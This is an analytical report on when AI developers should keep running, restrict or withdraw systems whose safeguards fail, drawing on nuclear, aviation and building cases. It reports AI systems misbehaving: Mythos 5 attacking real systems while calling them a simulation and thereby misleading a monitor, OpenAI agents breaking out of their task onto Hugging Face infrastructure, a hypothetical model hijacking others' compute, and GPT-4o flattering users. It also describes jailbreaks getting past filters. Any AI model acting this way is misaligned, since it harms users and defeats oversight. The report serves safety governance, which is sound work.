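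The Lion Air crash was a reason to doubt the model. About 240 of the aircraft were in service by then, and the first had entered service only 17 months earlier. At one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash by then was under 4 per cent. To keep believing its estimate, the FAA would have needed evidence that the directive had made crews much better at responding.

On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after other countries had done so. When Congress questioned the FAA that December about not grounding the aircraft after the first crash, the agency replied that it had used the 2018 estimate to validate its directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). But the directive relied on pilots' response, which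 was the weak point in the estimate.

Reactors run with broken equipment too, so the FAA's decision to allow a temporary measure was not unusual in itself. But unlike the 72-hour limit for a generator, July 2019 was only a forecast of when Boeing would finish the fix, and no one had agreed in advance to ground the aircraft if it was late. Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, so the number of people exposed to the fault grew while the company worked on it. It was also unclear who had accepted the risk. At a reactor, a licensed operator has to approve the determination, whereas the FAA refused to tell the committee who in the agency had known about the December analysis.

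Boeing's review after the first crash found gaps in its earlier work but no violation of the rules. The company had completed a failure analysis before it changed MCAS during flight testing, and had not repeated it afterwards. It had also promised buyers that existing 737 pilots would not need simulator training to fly the aircraft. Under a 2011 contract, it would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did need it, which gave it a strong reason to treat pilots as a reliable backup.

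The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors, limit how often it activated, and ensure that pilots could overpower it. Airlines had to install the changes and train pilots in a simulator. The FAA's original directive had asked pilots to compensate for the fault. The new requirements made the system less likely to fail and prepared pilots for the remaining failures.

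### Citicorp Center

Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at its corners. In 1978, a year after it opened, a student's questions led its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to check the effect of winds hitting the building diagonally. He calculated that these winds put much more force on some of the steel joints than he had allowed for. He had also recently learned that the builders had bolted the joints instead of welding them, which made the joints weaker.

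LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to bring the building down would strike about once every 16 years if a power cut disabled the damper that steadied it, and about once every 55 years if the damper worked. He told Citicorp, and from August to October welders reinforced more than 200 joints, mostly at night. The building stayed open while city officials and the Red Cross prepared for an evacuation and weather forecasters watched for storms. In September, Hurricane Ella approached the coast and then turned out to sea.

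On LeMessurier's figures, the chance of a collapse during three months of repairs was about 1.6 per cent without the damper and 0.5 per cent with it, before allowing for the hurricane season. This is close to the 2 per cent chance of a second 737 MAX crash before July on the FAA's assumptions. The outcomes were very different, but luck played a part in both. Citicorp also had more warning than the airlines, because a city usually has days to empty a building before a hurricane, while the pilots had seconds to respond to a faulty sensor.

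The public did not learn of the danger until 1995, when Joe Morgenstern told the story in *The New Yorker*. In 1978 Citicorp had described the work as a minor precaution, and a newspaper strike helped keep the matter quiet. Secrecy avoided panic, but it also prevented tenants and neighbours from deciding for themselves whether to stay away, and other engineers had to wait 17 years to learn from the mistake. The nuclear rules, by comparison, require a manufacturer that finds a dangerous defect to report where all the affected parts are.

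Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, later modelled the wind on a building of this shape and concluded that diagonal winds were probably less dangerous than LeMessurier had believed. The original building may therefore have been much safer than he feared, and the evidence that the repairs narrowly averted a disaster is weaker than the usual account suggests. He was still right to act on the calculation he had, because the repairs cost little compared with the collapse of an occupied skyscraper.

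### What carries over to AI

A developer can borrow much of the nuclear procedure without quantifying its safety margin. To argue that a system is safe enough, the developer already relies on certain safeguards, such as a working filter, a sealed test network or a person monitoring the agents. For each safeguard, the developer can decide in advance how to check it, how long the system may run without it, and what happens when that time runs out.

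A limiting condition for Anthropic's cyber tests would have required staff to check the network isolation before each batch of runs and stop at once if the check failed. AISI could have made monitoring its agents' actions a condition for giving them internet access.

Setting a time limit for the fix in advance also makes it easier to stop a popular system whose fault has not hurt anyone. The person who wants to stop it only has to show that the time has run out. Otherwise, colleagues can always argue that the fix is nearly ready.

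The reporting rules can be applied to AI for a similar reason. If developers had to report only after harm occurred, a developer that discovered a filter had been off for a month but found no victims would not have to report it. The nuclear duty to report an unanalysed condition would cover this case, and governments could write the same trigger into AI law with whatever deadline they choose. They would also need a threshold of seriousness, or they would receive the trivial reports that NRC staff wanted to stop.

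The check for a common cause is especially useful because two filters trained on similar examples may both miss the same attack, just as two generators may have the same bad bearing. In the Mythos 5 break-in, the model claimed during the attack that the internet was a simulation, and that claim later misled Anthropic's monitor too. A developer that loses one safeguard should therefore test the others against the same failure before relying on them.

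The 72-hour limit for a broken generator should not carry over to AI. A broken generator doesn't make the grid more likely to fail, but people are more likely to attack a model once they hear that a safeguard is down. Thousands of people could use a universal jailbreak within three days of its publication. A public product may therefore need a limit of hours or even minutes, while an internal system with few users and no route to the outside could reasonably have longer.

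A developer should also plan a shutdown so that the protections it still needs keep running, just as a reactor's cooling pumps must run after the reactor shuts down. Anthropic used Claude to review millions of transcripts for signs of break-ins. If a company switched off every copy of a suspect model, it might lose the tool it was using to find out how far the problem had spread. It would need another model or a sealed copy for that work.

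### Where the analogy breaks down

Nuclear deadlines rest on knowledge that AI developers do not have. The model specifications give the voltage a generator must reach and how many seconds it has to do so, and decades of operation have shown how often such machines fail. An AI developer can easily check that a filter is running, but not that it would stop an attack nobody has thought of. Limiting conditions for AI would therefore mostly establish whether safeguards are present, and a company could meet all of them while its margin was still too thin. Boeing's finding that it had broken no rules is a warning against treating compliance as proof of safety.

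AI systems also change too quickly for specifications to stay valid for long. Many reactors share a basic design and run for decades, so experience at one plant helps set the limits at another. A new model can have different abilities and find different ways around a safeguard. Even an update to an existing model can invalidate an earlier test, just as the change to MCAS invalidated Boeing's failure analysis. A developer would have to review its limits with every significant change, with little experience to base them on.

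The largest difference is that AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC. An operator that wants looser specifications generally needs the NRC to amend its licence, and inspectors can challenge an operability determination with technical evidence. The NRC must also approve a restart after a plant breaches a safety limit. An AI company that writes its own specifications can relax them as soon as they become inconvenient. Having a regulator doesn't guarantee safety, however. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had its own estimate of the risk and the power to ground the aircraft, but it let the aircraft keep flying until after a second crash.

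On balance, the analogy supports borrowing the nuclear procedure but not its numbers. Critics are right that a developer's first time limits would be partly guesswork, but a developer without limits would also have to guess, under commercial pressure. A developer can make the limits harder to evade by publishing them before release and giving the authority to stop the system to someone whose pay does not depend on keeping it running. Similarly, the NRC's model specifications let quality-assurance staff report to the plant's manager but require that they have enough freedom to be independent of "operating pressures".

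## Should the system keep running, be restricted or be withdrawn?

A time limit set in advance determines what to do when a known safeguard fails. Many shortfalls aren't covered by any such limit, and the developer then has to decide, while evidence is still coming in, whether to leave the system running, restrict it, or withdraw it until the margin is restored.

### The EU Code's rule

The European Commission's Code deals with this choice in Commitment 4. Measure 4.1 contains the criteria for acceptable risk, including the safety margin, and Measure 4.2 sets out what follows from them. A signatory may develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon will not be, it has to make them acceptable before proceeding. In particular, it will:

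- keep the model off the market, restrict it (for example by changing its licence or usage limits), withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
- add safety or security mitigations;
- identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

In EU product law, withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it also covers what customers already have. The difference hardly matters for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because cutting off access does both. For a model whose weights anyone can download, a recall would achieve little. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because developers could not enforce most restrictions on them.

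Read literally, Measure 4.2 lets a signatory keep a model with unacceptable risk in use only in a restricted form whose risk the signatory has judged acceptable, so the signatory cannot carry on as before while it works on a repair. This is a stricter rule than the FAA applied to the 737 MAX after the first crash.

However, the rule applies only once the company has determined that the risk is unacceptable. The measure sets no deadline for this determination and no threshold for how likely a shortfall must be. A developer that sees a 10 per cent chance that its filter is failing has not yet made the determination, so the rule does not apply to it. The Code's recitals include both scrutiny in proportion to the risk and precaution where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment, so people within the company could cite them to justify either waiting or stopping.

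The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, with measures that include recalls.

### A decision with three options

A simple calculation helps a developer decide what to do before it is sure that the safety margin has fallen short. Suppose the developer has some evidence that a filter is failing, and let p be the probability that the shortfall is real. The costs below are invented to illustrate the choice.

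Stopping the system completely means a loss of 1 unit a day in service, whether or not the shortfall is real. Running it normally causes no loss if the shortfall is not real and 50 units of harm a day if it is, so the expected loss is 50p a day, where p is the probability that the shortfall is real. The developer could also restrict the system, perhaps by switching off the feature that the filter protects. That means a loss of 0.2 units a day in service but removes 90 per cent of the harm, so the expected loss is 5p + 0.2 a day.

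| Probability that the shortfall is real | Continue | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 1 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 30% | 15 | 1.7 | 1 |

Continuing and restricting have the same expected loss when 50p = 5p + 0.2, which gives p = 0.44 per cent. Restricting and stopping have the same expected loss when 5p + 0.2 = 1, which gives p = 16 per cent. So the developer should continue if p is below 0.44 per cent, restrict if it is between 0.44 and 16 per cent, and stop if it is above 16 per cent.

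Both thresholds for acting are lower than most people would guess. The developer should run the system normally only if it is more than 99.5 per cent sure that nothing is wrong. It should stop running the system when the chance that something is wrong reaches about one in six, well before it has proof.

If no restriction were available, the developer would have to stop at 2 per cent. A working restriction lets it keep most of its service running instead, which is a good reason to build and test restrictions before anyone needs them.

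If the daily harm and lost benefit from each option stay the same, the length of the investigation doesn't affect whether to keep running, restrict or withdraw the system. A ten-day investigation just multiplies the total for each option by ten. But the daily amounts often change, for example when someone publishes a way round the filter.

### When the harm is permanent or the restriction is weak

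The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Continue below | Stop above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.44% | 16% |
| The restriction removes only 50% of the harm | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| The harm costs 500 a day instead of 50 | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| Both of these | 0.08% | 0.32% |
| A full stop costs 3 a day instead of 1 | 0.44% | 56% |

Irreversible harm belongs in the third row. If a faulty system overcharges customers, the company can refund them later, and if it stops the system, it can restart it. But it cannot undo a death or take back instructions for making a weapon. How much extra weight to give permanent harm is a value judgement, and a factor of ten may be too little for a catastrophe. The thresholds are also too low to apply precisely. In the first hours, nobody can tell a probability of 0.04 per cent from one of 0.4 per cent, so a developer facing credible evidence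 of catastrophic harm should not claim that the probability is below the threshold.

The restriction's effectiveness matters just as much. At p = 5 per cent, a restriction that removes 90 per cent of the harm has an expected cost of 0.45, less than half the cost of a stop. If it removes only 50 per cent, the expected cost is 1.45, and stopping would be better. In this example, a restriction can be the best choice only if it removes more than 20 per cent of the harm, because it costs 20 per cent as much as a stop.

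A developer may also be unsure whether the restriction works. If it is equally likely to remove 90 per cent of the harm or none, the developer should treat it as removing 45 per cent, and stop above about 2.9 per cent. This is likely when the restriction is a second filter that the same attack might also defeat.

### The case for stopping by default

The person who supplies the value of p for the calculation usually works for the company that would lose money if the system were stopped. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks among the reasons a developer may hesitate to pull a model. Competitors who keep selling their own models add to the pressure. Even an honest manager who has spent a year on a product will naturally find the innocent explanation for a bad test result more convincing.

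Evidence also tends to arrive late. In the months before Anthropic looked for break-ins by its models, its estimate of p would have been close to zero. A company that waits for proof is in effect choosing to keep the system running while harm accumulates, and that can happen quickly because automated systems fail faster than people can meet to discuss the failures.

If nobody trusts the estimate of p, the developer can compare how much worse each choice could be than the best alternative. If the shortfall is real, continuing is worse than stopping by 49 a day, and restricting is worse by 4.2. If the alarm is false, stopping is worse than continuing by 1 a day. A developer that wants to limit its worst mistake should therefore stop.

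OpenAI has adopted a version of this rule. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company introduced alerts within 30 minutes and told teams to pause activity if they could not quickly rule out a false positive.

### The case against it

The weakness of limiting the worst mistake is that it ignores probability. A developer who followed this rule strictly would stop the system for every rumour of severe enough harm.

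Even a sensible threshold produces many false alarms. When a developer stops at exactly 16 per cent, the stop will prove unnecessary about five times in six. The expected losses justified each of those stops, but it will not look that way to customers or to the executives who have to explain them. Staff may start to hesitate to raise the alarm, and managers may raise the threshold without telling anyone. If people learn to evade the rule in these ways, it will protect less than a milder rule that they follow.

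Stopping a system can also cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that users may come to depend on a newly deployed model's abilities. In their hypothetical example, a company limits a model's use but keeps full access for emergency services and energy companies on a list drawn up in advance, and helps other critical customers switch to a fallback. Defenders who use a model to find security holes also depend on it, because attacks continue while the model is unavailable.

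Finally, users who lose one system go to another, which may be worse. Developers should therefore count the difference between the harm with the system and the harm without it. If the substitutes would cause 80 per cent as much harm, stopping prevents only 10 of the 50 units a day. The threshold for stopping then rises from 2 per cent to 10 per cent if no restriction is available.

These objections are strong against shutting a system down but much weaker against restricting it. If a restriction costs a fifth as much as a shutdown, developers can often impose it on a false alarm without anyone wanting to abolish the practice. For most shortfalls, the best default is therefore to restrict the system at once, even on weak evidence, and set a deadline. If the developer cannot show by then that the alarm was false or that the restriction works, it should shut the system down. If the possible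 harm is catastrophic, or the developer has no tested restriction, it should shut the system down first and investigate afterwards.

### Claude Fable 5: a stop on thin evidence

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Three days after the release, Anthropic cut off all access to both.

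According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed the models under export controls on June 12, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* adds that the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

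The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that it had seen no evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak.

The dispute was over how far the researchers had got past the safeguards. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". It concluded that Amazon's method had got some requests in this margin past the classifiers, but had not unlocked the abilities that make the model dangerous. Results from older and weaker models supported this conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities,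 and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government:

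- earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, for testing;
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks;
- staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of existing cooperation, not as conditions for the models' return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

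If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown prevented very little harm, because attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could do the same work with an older model. It also left defenders without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, although the company reports that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

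A short suspension was still reasonable, because on June 12 the government knew that outsiders had bypassed the safeguards within three days of release, and it may not have known how much this helped them. But anyone could have tested older models on the same vulnerabilities without using Fable 5. The investigation should have started with that comparison, and once it was done, the case for denying everyone access was weak.

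Anthropic has since proposed to score jailbreaks on four criteria so that companies and governments can agree on their severity:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily others can find it.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first. The scale would help a developer quantify the harm of continuing, but Anthropic's promised response starts late. For the most severe class, Anthropic will begin deploying preliminary mitigations "upon confirmation of severity", and its example is a jailbreak already devastating power grids or banks. By then p is close to 100 per cent, and a developer following the decision example would have stopped the system much earlier.

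### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, operates robotaxis in Austin, Texas. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In autumn 2025, cameras on the city's school buses repeatedly filmed Waymo cars failing to stop. By November 20 this was happening about 1.5 times a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

Waymo had found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then set off again. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17. On November 20, the school district asked the company to restrict its service by not operating for about a third of the day. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m.

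The district, Austin ISD, wrote that five violations occurred after Waymo assured it on November 5 that the updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have received the new software yet, but school officials also counted at least three violations after the installation was complete.

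Waymo refused. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo says it believes the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. It also claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

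In December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with the federal road safety regulator. Under US car rules, a recall can consist of a software update. This one covered the fix Waymo had already installed, and the cars kept running.

The fix probably helped, but Waymo's cars still passed a stopped bus three more times. The district had issued its 20th citation by December 1, and Education Week (2026) reports a total of 23 incidents by January 23. At the old rate, there would have been about eight more violations in that period, after allowing two weeks for the holidays, and the chance of three or fewer would have been only about 3 per cent. This assumes that Waymo drove as much in Austin as before.

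The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases. On January 12, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

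A software fix aimed at the original fault could not be expected to prevent a human assistant's mistake. The district's restriction would have prevented it, because 7:55 falls within the hours when the district wanted the cars off the road. In general, a repair works only if the developer has found the right cause, whereas a restriction on when or where a system runs also protects against causes that nobody has discovered.

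Waymo's argument about substitutes still deserves weight. If its cars are that much safer around pedestrians, moving every ride to a human driver for a third of the day could injure more people than it protects, and the behavior of the five drivers on January 12 gives little reason to think people would do better. But the figure covers pedestrian crashes in general, and a car can be safer than a person on average yet worse at one task. A narrow restriction makes most sense in that case. For example, Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops during those hours and accepted most other rides.

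Nobody disputed that violations had occurred, so the decision depended on how much harm continuing would cause. With p at 100 per cent and the other costs as in the decision example, continuing is best only if a day's harm costs less than 0.22. Restricting is best between 0.22 and 8, and stopping is best above 8. On November 20, Waymo could reasonably argue that its three-day-old fix needed a chance to work, but it should have agreed then on what it would do if violations continued. In January violations were still occurring, with a new cause, and the district repeated its request. The NTSB was still investigating in March 2026.

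### Claude Opus 4.6: a model left running

In August 2026, Scott reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced explicit content, which Anthropic's usage rules forbid, in response to all 10 direct requests. A researcher had pushed the model further over several turns of conversation and reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding faults. The researcher had received only automated replies. The model remained in service and received about 1.17 million requests through Anthropic's programming interface on one day that month.

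Scott's account is second-hand, and he does not name the researcher or give the exact requests. If it is accurate, ten successes in ten tries are enough to show that the safeguard was failing. The true success rate for similar requests is then at least 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. As with Waymo, the remaining question is how much harm the failure does. Adults who asked for explicit text and received it have suffered little harm, so withdrawing the whole model would be out of proportion. An output filter for the banned material would be less disruptive, though Anthropic would also have to apply it to customers who reach the model through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

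The argument about worse substitutes does not help Anthropic here. Dubach (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company now recommends the lower-priced Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. On November 7 Opus 4.6 was still available as a legacy model, with retirement no earlier than February 5, 2027. Businesses that have built products on an old model need time to test a replacement, so a retirement date months away is sensible for a minor fault but far too late for a serious one.

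The automated replies are more worrying than the content. They may mean that nobody at Anthropic compared the options, and that the model stayed up because the report never reached anyone with the authority to restrict it. Someone should at least have tried the researcher's method on requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. If it had worked on those too, the harm would no longer have been minor, and the right response could have changed that same day from adding a filter to taking the model offline.

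## What corrections can be made to a system in use, and do they work?

A correction changes a system already in use to restore its safety margin. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can make many corrections, from blocking one customer to retraining the model. The quick ones mostly limit the damage and leave the fault in place. Corrections that address the fault take longer and can create new faults.

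### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues proposed "deployment corrections" in 2023 after finding very little public work on what a developer should do once a released model turns out to be dangerous. They sorted the ways of limiting access to a model into five kinds, which the table lists from mildest to most severe. The speeds in the table are rough and assume that the developer built the controls in advance.

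| Restriction | How fast it acts | What it costs users | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Minutes | Little if only abusers lose access, a lot if only approved users keep it | The model behaves the same for everyone who remains |
| Limit how often people can use the model | Minutes | Slower service, and automated products may stall | Each request is as risky as before |
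| Limit capabilities or features, for example by filtering outputs or reducing autonomy | Minutes for an existing switch, days or weeks for a new filter | Some legitimate work fails | The ability usually remains underneath |
| Forbid some uses, or take away tools such as web browsing | Minutes for a tool, longer for a policy that staff must enforce | Customers with those uses lose the product | People can hide what they are doing |
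| Shut the model down | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses the service | The fault is still there if the model returns |

Limiting how often a system is used reduces harm that grows with use. In the earlier example, a model gives five harmful answers a day across fifty million conversations. Cutting its use to ten million conversations a day would bring that back down to the one a day that the developer tolerates. The same limit would hardly hinder someone who needs only one answer, such as instructions for a weapon.

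A developer can keep serving a list of approved customers, such as hospitals, while cutting off everyone else. This works only if attackers cannot get into the approved accounts. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company considers such a list but shuts its model down completely because the attackers could probably hack the approved customers.

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it. They worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw models that other businesses have built products on.

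### The four stages of a response

The paper borrows a four-stage process from cybersecurity. In preparation, the developer decides what would trigger a correction, builds the controls and settles who may use them. During monitoring, it watches for those triggers. In execution, it first contains the problem, for example by disabling an account, and then addresses the cause. In recovery, it tests the repair, decides whether to restore service and works out why it missed the problem.

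In another invented case, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power for a task. At first about 15 per cent of answers are unrelated to the question, and within another hour about 30 per cent are. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that it is dealing with a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the company's playbook allows the team's leader to shut the model down without asking. Later tests show that the model itself was responsible for the hack.

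The automatic limit in this case trips when customers mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory. People see only about a tenth of the faulty answers, because the rest go to other software, so the limit cannot trip until about 30 per cent of all answers are wrong. A developer should start from the failure rate it wants to catch and work out how many of those failures people would report.

Three years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed this kind of preparation as work to be done. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for the paper, which ranked frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI incidents third among the most cost-effective ways to improve security. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, including Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's misconfigured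 tests.

### Changing the instructions and tools

A developer can change a model's behaviour without modifying the model itself. One way is to rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Another is to change the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task during hacking exercises. The company compared the light, generic instructions it uses in research with the instructions and harness from its public products, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the product instructions and harness could cut the tendency to less than 1 per cent of its original level, according to OpenAI's technical report on the attack.

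OpenAI ran this test itself, already knowing which behaviour to look for. It doesn't report the underlying rates or the number of runs, and "can" may mean that 100 times was the best result. It refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another. It also changed the instructions and the harness together, so nobody can tell which did more. An effect this large is probably real, but the exact figure should not go into a safety case until somebody has repeated the test.

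Even a hundredfold reduction in the breakout rate may not be enough when many agents run at once. Suppose 30 per cent of agents would break out under the old instructions and 0.3 per cent under the new ones. If 1,000 agents run independently, the chance that at least one breaks out is still 95 per cent. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents shared what they found, so one success could help the others.

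A check on the agent's actions can catch some of what the instructions miss. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent takes it. The reviewer can block the action or ask the user. When OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

New instructions suppress a tendency without removing it, so anyone who runs the model with different instructions may get the old behaviour back. Fixes to the environment a model runs in have a similar weakness. OpenAI closed the routes its agents had been using on July 5 and 6, but by July 8 agents had found another.

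### Replacing a filter

Filters sit outside the model too, and a developer can redesign them when testers get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one such redesign. The old system used one classifier to judge the user's request and another to judge the answer. The new system judges the answer in the context of the request.

Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the old system, taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. Each jailbreak got answers to all the forbidden test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the new system, testers found one, which took 100 hours. The researchers had set the classifiers to refuse about 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, so the improvement did not come from just blocking more.

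If a developer expects attackers to spend 50 hours, the redesign raises the safety margin from a factor of about 0.5 to a factor of 2. But the factor of 2 is based on a single jailbreak and on the tester's own record of the time. Another tester might have found the same jailbreak in 40 hours.

Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 was narrower. Its new classifier targets the one technique that Amazon's researchers reported, and by Anthropic's figures, up to 1 per cent of attempts using that technique still get through.

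A filter's 1 per cent failure rate matters a lot if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. If the developer suspends accounts after five blocked attempts, the chance drops to about 5 per cent per account. A developer should therefore combine a new filter with limits on users. These figures understate the risk, because real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts.

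The new classifier also made Fable 5 less useful. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that when the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, retested the model after its return. Its debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and its score for restructuring code from 73.6 to 38.4. Nobody has independently verified these results. If they are right, Anthropic closed one narrow bypass but removed much of what programmers wanted from the model. Anthropic said it would refine the filter over the following weeks.

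### Agents that repair their own damage

An agent can delete files, install software or send messages, and stopping it does not undo any of that. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested a system that makes the agent repair the damage it causes. Developers write rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies which tool triggers a check, what counts as an incident and how to repair it. Under one rule, an agent that copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder must delete the copy, confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed and abandon its task. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

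The researchers gave 1,210 risky tasks to three kinds of agent, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and these led to 757 incidents. They also ran two ablations, each removing one part of the system to see how much it contributed. In the first, they removed the written repair steps and left the agent to work out its own. In the second, they ran a sample of tasks without blocking rules, then repeated them twice with the rules the agents had written in the meantime.

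| Agent | Incidents detected | Repaired without written steps | Repaired with written steps | Incidents in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 542 of 567 | Not tested | Not tested | 54, 6, 0 |
| Acts in a simulated home | 143 of 143 | 81% | 92% | 67, 5, 2 |
| Uses a web browser | 44 of 47 | 77% | 98% | 8, 1, 0 |

Written repair steps clearly helped, and they also made the agents' repairs about a quarter faster. The browser agent's 98 per cent repair rate covers only the incidents it detected. It repaired 43 of all 47, or 91 per cent. The improvement from written steps supports O'Brien and colleagues' emphasis on preparation, since an agent that has just caused an accident is bad at improvising a response.

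The fall in incidents over three rounds is limited evidence that the rules work, because the agents repeated the same tasks. Nine rules stopped all 54 of the coding agent's incidents, so the rules did cover more than one task each. But the experiment doesn't show how well they would work on new kinds of task, or against a person trying to get round them.

Repair is often impossible. The researchers judged the damage irreversible in 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, and those 18 account for 78 per cent of the coding agent's incidents. For example, an agent cannot take back a secret it has posted online. AIR checks for incidents only after each action, so in these cases it can help only by preventing the next incident.

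AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, but it made those tasks take at least 40 per cent longer. A more serious weakness is that the agent judges its own conduct. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing real systems as a simulation while it attacked them, and a model that reasons like this could conclude that no incident had occurred. AIR looks useful against accidents, but a developer needs a separate monitor if it suspects the model itself.

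### The GPT-4o rollback

A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. The best-documented example followed an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, when 500 million people were using the chatbot each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger people's mental health or make them emotionally dependent on the model.

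The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite their concerns because the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

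OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was especially weak evidence because users will say they like a model that flatters them.

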